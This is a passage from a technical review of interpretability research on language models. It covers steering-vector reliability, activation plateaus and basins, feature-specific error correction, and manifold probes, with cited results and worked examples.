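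Factuality could still be linear despite these results, because a clearly negative margin means that true and false answers are still separated along the same line, with their sides swapped. The results contradict the assumption that one side always means "factual". The direction may encode something closer to "the answer that fits the current role", which would explain why the margin followed the speaker in the scripted argument. Lampinen and colleagues trained only on generic questions. A probe trained on topical questions from many role-playing conversations might find a direction that keeps true answers on the same side. The flip also isn't evidence of sensitive dynamics, since a whole conversation is a very large change of input.

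A push at the answer token comes too late to change the answer, so for steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the token just before it, to predict "Yes" or "No". In an empty context, a push along this direction moved the model towards "Yes". The same push still did so after the consciousness conversation, but moved the model towards "No" after the chakras conversation. A vector's effect in one long conversation may therefore reverse in another. The experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction that flipped has any causal role, because the steering direction was fitted at a different token position.

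### Agreement among the example differences

To build a steering vector from contrasting pairs, we take the difference Δᵢ between the activation that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't for each pair i. The steering vector s is the mean of these differences, which can hide a lot of disagreement between pairs. Agreement is usually measured by the cosine of the angle θᵢ between Δᵢ and s.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how well agreement predicts steering. They built vectors for 36 assistant behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs each. On 500 new prompts, they measured how much steering changed the difference between the logit of the answer matching the behaviour and that of the other answer. Steering worked on average, but it shifted this difference the wrong way on about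 a third of the prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction.

Braun also reports how long the individual differences are compared with their mean. This ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. It can be converted into a cosine. Since s is the mean of the Δᵢ, s·s is the mean of Δᵢ·s, and dividing by the length of s gives

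|s| = mean of |Δᵢ| cos θᵢ

A ratio of 2 therefore means an average cosine of about 0.5 (with longer differences counting for more), and a ratio above 4 means an average below 0.25. Even for the behaviours that steer best, the differences are far from perfectly aligned.

Separation along the steering vector was the other useful predictor. Braun projected the activations onto s and computed

d′ = |difference between the class means| / √(average of the two class variances)

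A larger d′ was associated with stronger and more reliable steering. This is because a fixed shift can move most of one tight cluster onto another, but can't do so when the two clusters largely overlap.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where the behaviour has a nonlinear representation. Low agreement is consistent with that explanation, but it could have other causes. The dataset may mix several behaviours, each with its own linear direction. The answer tokens can also lower agreement, however the behaviour is represented. If the matching answer is "A" in half the pairs and "B" in the other half, the difference between the two letters points in opposite directions in the two halves. Sampling noise is a less likely cause here, since vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector for most behaviours.

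High agreement can also mislead. The differences agreed much more closely when the prompts explicitly told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, and without a prefilled answer, ten pairs of these prompts were enough for a stable vector. But the vectors from these prompts steered no better than the others. The pairs presumably agreed partly because they shared the same instructions. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but much less useful for choosing between formats.

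### Varying the strength of the push

If later layers respond linearly, doubling the strength α in h + αv doubles the effect, and a negative α reverses it. The five-layer tanh map fails this test. With a starting value of −0.01, adding 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 changes the output by 0.15, 0.96, 1.92 and 1.96 respectively. The first doubling multiplies the effect by more than six, and the last barely changes it.

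A threshold-shaped curve is weak evidence of a nonlinear response if the vertical axis is a probability. Suppose two answers compete, the logit difference starts at −4, and each unit of intervention strength adds 2. The probability of the target answer then goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. This looks like a threshold, although the logit difference rises linearly. Researchers should therefore plot logit differences.

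Normalisation can also make the effect level off, even when the concept is linear. As αv grows much larger than h, the rescaled state approaches the direction of v and stops changing. Adding a very large αv can also ruin the text the model generates.

Each example should have its own curve. Braun scores a behaviour by the slope of the average logit difference over seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, but that average can rise steadily while the logit difference falls for many individual examples. A sharp jump in individual logit curves, at strengths that leave the text intact, is evidence against a constant linear response. The push may have moved the state into another basin.

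### Predicting success before steering

A cheap forecast of where steering will work would save much of this effort. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile, which consists of three quantities measured at each layer:

| Quantity | How it is computed | Reported relation to steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, A_lin | Share of prompts where the logit lens gives the correct next token | 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts; 0.72 to 0.87 across layers |
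| Probe gap, Δ | A_mlp − A_lin, where A_mlp is the accuracy after a small trained nonlinear network corrects the state | No correlation reported |
| Perturbation sensitivity, λ | Average change in the logits per unit of random push | −0.73 to −0.99 across layers |

The correlations are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two orderings agree perfectly. Those across concepts compare each concept's best A_lin with its largest steering effect, for up to 24 two-way concepts in each of five models. Those across layers come from five broader families of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, such as arithmetic and geography. The sensitivity formula is

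λ(ℓ) = (1/K) Σₖ |f(h + rεₖ) − f(h)| / r

where h is the state at layer ℓ, f runs the rest of the network and returns the logits, each εₖ is a random direction of length 1, r is 1% of the length of h, and K is 10. Despite the symbol, λ is a plain growth factor and not an exponent.

A_lin is the most convincing of the three, with some qualifications. Most concepts that the logit lens can't read at all also have no steering effect, and these easy cases raise the correlation between A_lin and steering effects. Among concepts with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two. Part of the correlation also comes from depth, because both A_lin and steering effects rise towards the end of the network. After Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation across layers fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

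Steering at the layer with the best A_lin, excluding the last layer, came within 1% of the strongest steering effect in all five families. The simpler rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer did almost as well, achieving 79–100% of the strongest effect.

A_lin measures whether a concept lines up with the model's output layer, a narrower property than linearity. Billa found that a trained logistic regression exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, although steering at early layers had no effect. If the regression was separating the same groups used for steering, that accuracy is less impressive, because always guessing the larger group would have scored 98% on the sequence family. The results also cover only single next tokens. Steering at the middle layer failed for these factual answers, but it works for some broader behaviours.

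The probe gap is harder to interpret because it compares an untrained linear readout with a trained nonlinear one, so some of the gap may come from the training. On geography questions at layer 22, the ordinary logit lens scored 0.26, while a tuned lens, which adds a trained linear correction, scored 0.70. Since no probe can score above 1, this linear correction closed more than half of the gap, whatever its exact size. A large Δ is therefore weak evidence of nonlinear encoding until someone has tried a trained linear readout.

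The correlations for sensitivity look impressive, but Billa did not control them for depth. In the arithmetic family, λ fell steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24 while A_lin rose. Part of that fall may occur simply because the residual stream grows longer with depth. If a 1% push has the same effect at two layers, λ is half as large at the layer where the state is twice as long. The use of random directions is another weakness, because a steering vector may grow quite differently. λ may still be a useful warning, but these data don't show that instability makes steering fail.

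### Random and orthogonal vectors

A steering vector should have a larger effect on the target behavior than a random vector of the same length. If it doesn't, the effect isn't specific to the direction. The prompts may already have been close to switching answers, or any large push may damage the text in a way that the scoring model misclassifies as the trait.

Adding an orthogonal vector tests something else, namely whether the steering vector is the only one that produces its effect. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that vectors with orthogonal perturbations kept 95–100% of the original steering efficacy. A later version of the work, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, gives the reasoning. For small pushes the change in the logits is Jv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀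 = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ also works, so behaviour alone can't single out v. The proof takes the Jacobian at one prompt, however. To be indistinguishable everywhere, v₀ would have to satisfy the equation at every prompt, which is a much stronger condition.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They compared steering by v with steering by v plus a random orthogonal vector, and scored the text with trained classifiers. The average difference was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and they counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. In a separate test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, even on prompts of the same kind as those used to build the vectors.

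This is less surprising than it sounds, because the combined vector still contains all of v, and there is no particular reason for an unrelated vector to cancel the effect of v. The perturbations were also not the invisible vectors of the proof, because they changed the logits. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moved them by another 118, though the classifier scores barely changed.

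Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even further, by 166. This is close to the distance expected from geometry alone. The replacement removes v's effect and adds a new one, and if these two changes are at right angles, their combined size is √(113² + 118²), or about 164.

These objections don't change the general conclusion that good steering doesn't prove a vector is the model's own representation of a concept. This isn't evidence against linearity, though. If a network's output were exactly w·h, the concept would be perfectly linear, yet every steering vector v with the same value of w·v would have the same effect. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives assumptions under which a unique direction could be recovered, including sparsity and consistency across layers.

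Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to check whether a vector matches an independently found feature. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four steering methods at five layers. The matching feature was among the top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. Vectors from analytical methods mostly matched formatting and syntax features.

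This is good evidence that a steering vector usually differs from the autoencoder feature with the same label, but it doesn't establish which of them, if either, is the model's representation. The autoencoder may have split the concept among many features, or the feature may be badly labelled. The two can also differ when everything is linear, because the best vector for reading a linear feature can differ from the vector that the network adds, as in the "cat" and "happy" example.

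### A linear account with overlapping concepts

Overlap between linear concepts might explain uneven steering results. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed direction for every concept but drops the requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal. That requirement is hard to meet because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions.

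The difference between a state r and a target state that produces fluent text expressing the concept defines the axis of the cylinder. This difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must sum to zero. The normal plane summarizes these perpendicular parts in two dimensions. It is spanned by the target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction of the other concepts' perpendicular parts.

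A real steering vector never follows the axis exactly. Gao and colleagues write its deviation in the normal plane as a sum of the concepts' components perpendicular to the axis, weighted by β. The deviation helps steering when the target concept's weight exceeds the sum of the other weights. Otherwise, it weakens or blocks the effect. These two cases divide the plane into sensitive and insensitive sectors.

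With two concepts in two dimensions, the plane becomes a line. If the target contributes (1, 1) and the other concept contributes (1, −1), the axis is (2, 0). The steering vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are both 14° from the axis, but the first leans towards the target and should work well, while the second leans towards the other concept. If the two contributions are swapped, the axis is still (2, 0), but the second vector is now the one that leans towards the target. Someone who sees only the difference between the states can therefore measure how far a vector deviates from the axis but can't tell whether the deviation helps. Gao and colleagues set out to prove this asymmetry.

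They report consistent evidence for the cylindrical structure across 100 concepts and several models, and they cite work by Bas and Novak (2025) in which separability did not reliably predict steering. With three or more concepts, however, adding the same constant to every β leaves the deviation unchanged, because the sideways parts cancel, but can reverse the inequality that defines the sectors. The definition therefore needs an additional rule for choosing the weights. Since the sector can't be inferred in advance, the theory is also better at explaining failures afterwards than at predicting them.

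A vector can work on one example and fail on the next because concepts overlap or because layers are sensitive. Computing Jv for each example, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers and v is the vector, helps distinguish these causes. If the later layers are close to linear, Jv should be nearly the same for every example, and the examples should differ mainly in their starting activations. If Jv changes direction between examples, overlap among fixed directions can't be the whole explanation.

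## Mapping the regions where a network absorbs or amplifies a push

The Jacobian predicts how later layers respond to a very small push, but steering vectors are usually too large for that prediction to be reliable, so researchers apply pushes of many sizes and plot the results. In the tanh map, subtracting 0.45 from a starting value of 0.50 changes the five-layer output by 0.0002, while subtracting 0.55 changes it by 1.99. A range of push sizes over which the output barely changes is called an activation plateau. In this map, the plateau ends where the push moves the state across zero. Language models have plateaus too, and mapping them shows how far a state is from the nearest boundary.

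### Rotating an activation

Most of these experiments rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turn an activation a by an angle α towards a direction d:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| d⊥/|d⊥|

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. The two terms of a(α) are perpendicular, so a(α) has length |a| at every angle. Researchers replace a with a(α) in the model, run the later layers, and measure how far a late activation has moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which that distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

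Norm matching keeps the length of the state fixed. This matters because adding a vector changes the state's length as well as its direction. A transformer layer normalises its input, so its update is about the same size however long the state is, and a state ten times as long turns only about a tenth as far. Finlayson and colleagues met this problem with straight-line probes, where the layers did little more than add a constant at the far ends of the lines.

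A straight line between two activations has a different flaw. If the activations have equal length and are at right angles, the state at the midpoint has only 71% of their length, and its direction changes twice as fast there as at either end. The response can therefore steepen in the middle even if the network has no boundary there.

The angles in these experiments are large. Rotating an activation a by an angle α moves it a distance of 2|a| sin(α/2), so a 40° rotation is a push of 68% of the activation's length. A 1% push is a rotation of about 0.6°.

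Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, made early measurements of this kind on GPT-2 small. They rotated the last token's activation near the start of the network towards random directions. For activations from real text, the output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. For random activations with the same mean and covariance, they began to change immediately. Random directions that ignored the covariance had much less effect than directions that matched it. Rotating towards another real activation seemed to change the output at a smaller angle than rotating towards a random one, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that comparison because the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

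The student thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines the plateau of a state *a* as the connected set of states around *a* whose outputs lie within a distance *r* of *a*'s output. The plateau's size depends on the threshold *r*, and a larger *r* can only enlarge it. Any continuous network has plateaus in this sense, even an untrained one, so a response curve that stays flat and then rises steeply is more informative than the existence of a plateau.

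Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions, but some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others, depending on the measure of response. The least sensitive never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive crossed it almost immediately. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the peak response of the less responsive one. Halving or doubling this threshold did not change their conclusions.

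### Stable regions

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) began the wider study of these plateaus. A stable region is a part of activation space where small changes have little effect on the output, with high sensitivity at its edges. The researchers recorded the last-token activations A and B for two prompts after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation moved.

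For prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed, jumped, then barely changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the mist and dust prompts share a region. That is plausible, but they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line rules out a sudden jump but doesn't show that the total change was small.

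They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump became sharper in larger models and later in training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, which suggests that the geometry of straight-line interpolation is not enough to explain the jump. The regions are much larger than the pieces that individual units divide the space into. A path that crossed one visible boundary typically changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of feed-forward gates.

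Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but reported that Gemma was an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured clear plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the Gemma version or the method.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its feed-forward networks. They interpolated between two prompts by rotation and fixed the output of one kind of component at its average over the path. Fixing the attention outputs changed the curves slightly, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper as the number of layers between the push and the measurement increased. They also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, although that version was fine-tuned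 from a model with layer normalisation.

The Jacobians of the feed-forward networks rose sharply at the boundary. The measured response to a small push on a plateau can therefore be low even when a steering vector could reach a boundary.

### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues extended these maps to whole circles and spheres. Their spherical probe works as follows:

1. Take an activation x and a unit vector u at right angles to it, and form the circle γ(θ) = |x|(u sin θ + x̂ cos θ), where x̂ is x rescaled to length 1.
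2. Pass every point of the circle through a block f of one or more layers to obtain a closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)).
3. Plot the speed |dη/dθ|, which is the distance the output moves per unit of angle. A low speed means that the block spreads nearby points apart less than it does elsewhere on the circle.

A second perpendicular vector turns the circle into a sphere, and the change in area replaces the speed.

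Natural activations sit in low-expansion basins, with peaks in output speed roughly 90° to either side. These basins don't necessarily meet the stricter definition of a region whose points move closer together. The input moves around the circle at speed |x|, so the block brings points closer only where the output speed is below |x|, and even the lowest output speed on the circle can be above |x|.

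The speed at a single activation does not distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones, so Finlayson and colleagues drew circles through pairs of activations and passed the circles through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. They made the synthetic activations either by sampling from a Gaussian with the natural mean and covariance or by shuffling each coordinate independently among real activations. Two natural activations usually had separate basins with a barrier of high speed between them, while two synthetic activations usually shared a basin.

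They then used the barrier's height to distinguish 128 natural pairs from 128 synthetic pairs, counting the height as zero when a pair shared a basin. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

| Model | Natural against Gaussian pairs | Natural against shuffled pairs |
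|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |

Distance alone is unlikely to explain this separation, because Gaussian pairs have the same average squared distance as natural pairs. Later layers respond to some structure in natural activations that the mean and covariance do not capture.

A sum of learned feature directions doesn't fully capture that structure either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations built from sparse-autoencoder directions lack the plateaus that surround real activations. This is evidence against using these synthetic activations as substitutes for real ones. It doesn't refute linear features, because the cause may be the autoencoder or how the experimenters combined its directions.

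The maps are one- or two-dimensional slices of a space with about 4,096 dimensions, so two regions that look separate on a map may be connected outside the slice. A barrier on the circle between two activations shows that this route crosses a region of high expansion, but another route may avoid it. A minimum on the circle may also be a maximum in a direction outside the slice.

In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also removed all the context except a marker at the start of the text to isolate the feed-forward layers. Like Fernando and Guitchounts's single-token Jacobians, this setup leaves out shifts of attention among earlier words. They found similar patterns of norm growth with the full context, but this does not show that the barriers between basins stay the same.

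### Steering from one basin to another

If natural activations sit in separate basins, a steering vector may work by moving the state from one basin to another. The state would stay in its original basin if the push were too weak, and could overshoot the target basin if it were too strong.

Finlayson and colleagues first illustrate this with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their steering vector is the mean difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. The maps along this vector often showed two basins, one containing refusals and the other compliant responses. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later tokens also tended to fall in that basin. This example shows that a well-placed push to one token can make the model refuse, but it doesn't show how often such a push works.

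They also found basins for English, Chinese and Greek in Llama, with English covering the largest area. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two smaller models, where steering from Chinese into English resembles relaxing into a stable basin. In that paper, the basin is an interpretation of steering results, and the geometry differed between the two models.

The English-to-Chinese test measures whether basins help in practice. The vector is the difference between the average activations for English and Chinese Wikipedia text at layer 16. All methods use the same vector and differ only in its strength. The untuned method uses the vector unscaled, and the tuned method uses the single strength that worked best on 1,000 English activations. For each token, the basin-based method maps the speed along the vector and moves the state to the deepest minimum in the steered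 direction, up to a maximum strength. If the only second minimum is in the opposite direction, it doesn't steer the token, since the model is probably producing Chinese already. If there is no second minimum, which happened less than 0.5% of the time, it uses the tuned strength.

The table shows what the model produced when it always chose its most likely next token, for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens and 10,000 tokens from other web pages. The percentages don't add up to 100 because punctuation and other neutral tokens count as neither.

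| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Basin-based | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The oracle tries different strengths on each test token and keeps the best, so it is an upper limit and not a usable method. On the other web text, which is out of distribution for the tuning, the basin-based method cut non-Chinese output by 19%, from 8.18% to 6.61%. This closes 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle, compared with only 9% on Wikipedia. All differences are statistically significant.

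Basins therefore help here, but much less than tuning a single number, which reduced non-Chinese output on the other web text by 10.6 percentage points. The basins reduced it by another 1.6. The comparison also omits a simple alternative, which is to choose each token's strength so that its projection onto the vector matches the Chinese average. That method also adapts to each token but needs only a dot product. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the basins and how much from using a different strength for each token. The test also checks only the script of the next token, not whether the Chinese text made sense.

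### Linear directions with a nonlinear response

Researchers can also use maps of plateaus to test whether particular linear directions are special to the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions must then overlap, so every active feature interferes slightly with others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress this interference without suppressing the features themselves, which they call feature-specific error correction. This theory predicts that a push along one feature should break the plateau sooner than a push of the same size spread over two.

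To test this, they take two directions, make them perpendicular to the activation and to each other, and mix them as cos(φ)d₁ + sin(φ)d₂. If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles for the separate directions and α is the breaking angle for the mixture, they fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This equation describes a superellipse. When each axis is scaled by its own breaking angle, p = 2 gives a circle, so mixtures break the plateau at the same scaled distance as the separate directions. When p is above 2, the curve bulges towards a square and mixtures need a larger push. Because of the scaling, p doesn't depend on whether one direction is more sensitive than the other.

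In Gemma-2-9B, rotating activations at layer 2 gave these exponents:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (mean differences) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Optimised for a large later effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
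| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive directions cover 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, serve as a control. The differences between randomly paired activations are the strictest control, because they are averaged in the same way but share no concept. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, with medians around 2.3 overall. When the experimenters rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily to about 2.

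An exponent of 2.3 implies a modest effect. If two directions have the same breaking angle, sin α for an equal mixture is larger than for either direction alone by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1.046 when p is 2.3. For example, if each direction breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at about 31.5°. The true effect could be larger, because a contrastive direction may only approximate the feature. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to 2.3–2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true feature directions.

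These results support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because a fixed vector, averaged over 30 or more pairs of prompts, produces a distinctive response in unrelated contexts. But the response is nonlinear. If the later layers were linear, there would be no plateau, and the squared size of the response would be a quadratic function of the push (p = 2). A quadratic function can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions, so it couldn't provide the error correction that superposition needs.

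The fitted exponent could also arise if the later layers were linear but their responses to d₁ and d₂ pointed slightly away from each other. The true curve would then be a tilted ellipse, which also bulges outwards over positive mixtures, the only ones the experiment covers. A cosine of about −0.09 between the two responses would delay an equal mixture by as much as p = 2.3 does. To explain the result, this would have to happen across most of the contrastive pairs, which seems unlikely. Testing d₁ − d₂ as well would distinguish the two explanations, because a tilted ellipse that bulges along d₁ + d₂ must be dented along d₁ − d₂.

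A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Error correction or insensitivity

A plateau shows that a push has little effect on the output, but not that the network has corrected the push. Any well-trained model should respond similarly to similar inputs, so we should expect some insensitivity around natural activations even without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect this kind of learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface.

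The residual stream lets us distinguish correction from insensitivity. If later layers were completely insensitive to a push δ, the stream would still carry δ forward unchanged. Removing δ requires some layer to write a vector that opposes it.

Relative measurements can make a push that later layers leave unchanged look like one they absorb. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to layers of LLaMA-2-7B and divided the resulting change by the length of the state at each later layer. With noise at 1% of the state's length, the relative change usually grew after early layers and shrank after middle and late ones. The perturbed state also turned back towards the original direction. Jing and colleagues describe this as active absorption, but the state gets longer with depth, so even a push that later layers left unchanged would become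 relatively smaller, and the two directions would move closer.

With a push of 0.01%, the relative change grew from all three layers they tested. They attribute the reversal to nonlinear layers that absorb only larger pushes, but rounding could also produce it. They ran their pruning experiments in FP16, whose rounding error of up to 0.049% per operation is larger than the push. In an experiment in *Chaos in reason*, the change in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the initial push (fitted exponent 0.993) until the push became so small that FP16 precision set a constant minimum change. Such a minimum looks like growing amplification as the push shrinks. Repeating the 0.01% test in 32-bit precision would show which explanation is right.

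The measurements at 1% are still useful for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer. When Jing and colleagues used them this way, with 70% of the weights removed, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 30.55 to 23.19 under one pruning method. A random adjustment tuned in the same way raised it to 36.72. The layers therefore differ in how much a disturbance matters, whatever the mechanism.

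The layers' updates give better evidence of active correction. Finlayson and colleagues found that many layers shorten synthetic activations. A layer can only do this if its update points partly against the activation, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their norms grew at closer to the natural rate.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found opposing updates during ordinary processing too. In five of seven model families, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the previous layer's update. The pattern was missing early in OLMo's pretraining and appeared later. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution made the next layer adjust its correction roughly in proportion. The paper suggests this is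 one reason steering often needs very large vectors.

This mechanism can't fully explain plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus but showed no such reversal between adjacent layers. A roughly proportional correction also wouldn't create a threshold by itself. To test a steering vector, a researcher can subtract the ordinary run's activations from the steered run's at every layer and track the absolute size of the difference along the direction of the original push. If the size stays the same while the output barely changes, the later layers are not responding to the push, whereas if it shrinks, they are removing the push.

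## Fitting curves and local maps instead of one direction

Maps of plateaus and basins show how later layers respond when activations are moved along a chosen line, but the network may never produce the activations on that line. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154.3° apart. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is cos(77.1°), or about 0.22, from the centre, where no day's activations lie. A path around the circle stays at radius 1 and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

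Here, a manifold is a curve or curved surface on which related activations lie. Fitting one is worth considering when a concept has several values in a known arrangement, such as days, ages or places. A yes/no concept has only two class averages, which are enough to define a straight line but not a curve.

### How to fit a curve

1. Choose the concept variable and its shape. A weekday is an angle, a release year is a point on a line, and a location is a point on a map.
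2. Find the subspace in which activations vary with that variable. Averaging all activations that share a value cancels much of the unrelated content.
3. Fit a smooth curve or surface through the averages. A common choice is a cubic spline, which joins cubic pieces smoothly.
4. Predict the activations for values left out of the fit.
5. Intervene along the curve and compare the outputs with those from a linear method.

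The fourth step is easy to skip. A spline can pass exactly through all seven weekday averages however they are arranged, so a good fit to them is no evidence of a circle. A better test is to leave out Wednesday, fit the other six days and measure how far the curve is from Wednesday's average. On a perfect circle, the midpoint between Tuesday and Thursday is 0.62 radii from the center, so a linear prediction misses Wednesday by 0.38 radii. The curve's error has to be smaller than that.

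Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, combines the second and third steps in the Manifold Probe. An ordinary regression probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe also searches for the target. Given activations xᵢ with concept values zᵢ, it minimises

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w|w|² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

over the function f, the weights w and the constant b. The first term is the prediction error, the second keeps the weights small, and the third penalises functions that bend sharply. The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. The probe then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it regresses the activations on each function fₖ to get a vector uₖ, which gives the curve

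φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

How well a linear probe works depends on the target it predicts. If the weekdays lie on a perfect circle, a linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, can explain at most 66% of the variance, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1. The Manifold Probe could instead use the cosine and sine of the day's angle as targets, which a linear readout predicts exactly.

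Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and with 17,381 places in the United States, keeping half of each set for testing. At layer 16, a rotation of the top five time functions roughly separated the decades. Their R² (the share of variance explained) was between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data. Many of the rotated place functions each picked out a single state. A probe for the year or the latitude alone would miss this structure. But the most predictable time function was almost the year, and an ordinary linear probe for the year did about as well. All these functions are linear readouts of the activation, so the curve is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis if features can have several dimensions.

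The steering test is less informative about curves. Modell added αφ(z) to the activation at the last token of a title, with α = 100, and measured how often the model then gave a release year within two years of z. Success peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and fell to the unsteered level by layer 20. Modell compared these results with unsteered runs, not with a linear method. Because φ(z) is defined as the estimated shift that the year z causes, α = 100 pushes the state far beyond the fitted curve. In effect, the experiment uses 70 separate steering vectors, one per year, whose directions follow a curve. An obvious baseline would be the mean difference for each year, without smoothing across years.

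The probe also needs a lot of data. Modell estimates that probing the largest models might require tens of thousands of labelled examples, or reducing the number of dimensions first.

### Finding curves without labels

Bilinear autoencoders look for manifolds without being given a concept variable. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the linear latents of a sparse autoencoder with quadratic ones,

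zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

where each Wᵢ is a matrix. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the weekday plane. With W = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ, the latent equals (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)², the squared distance from the centre within that plane. It has the same value all the way around the circle, so one latent can detect that the activation represents some weekday. The position within the plane then gives the day.

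The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix X = xxᵀ, which contains every product of two activation coordinates. Training minimises

‖X − 𝒲ᵀ𝒲X‖²

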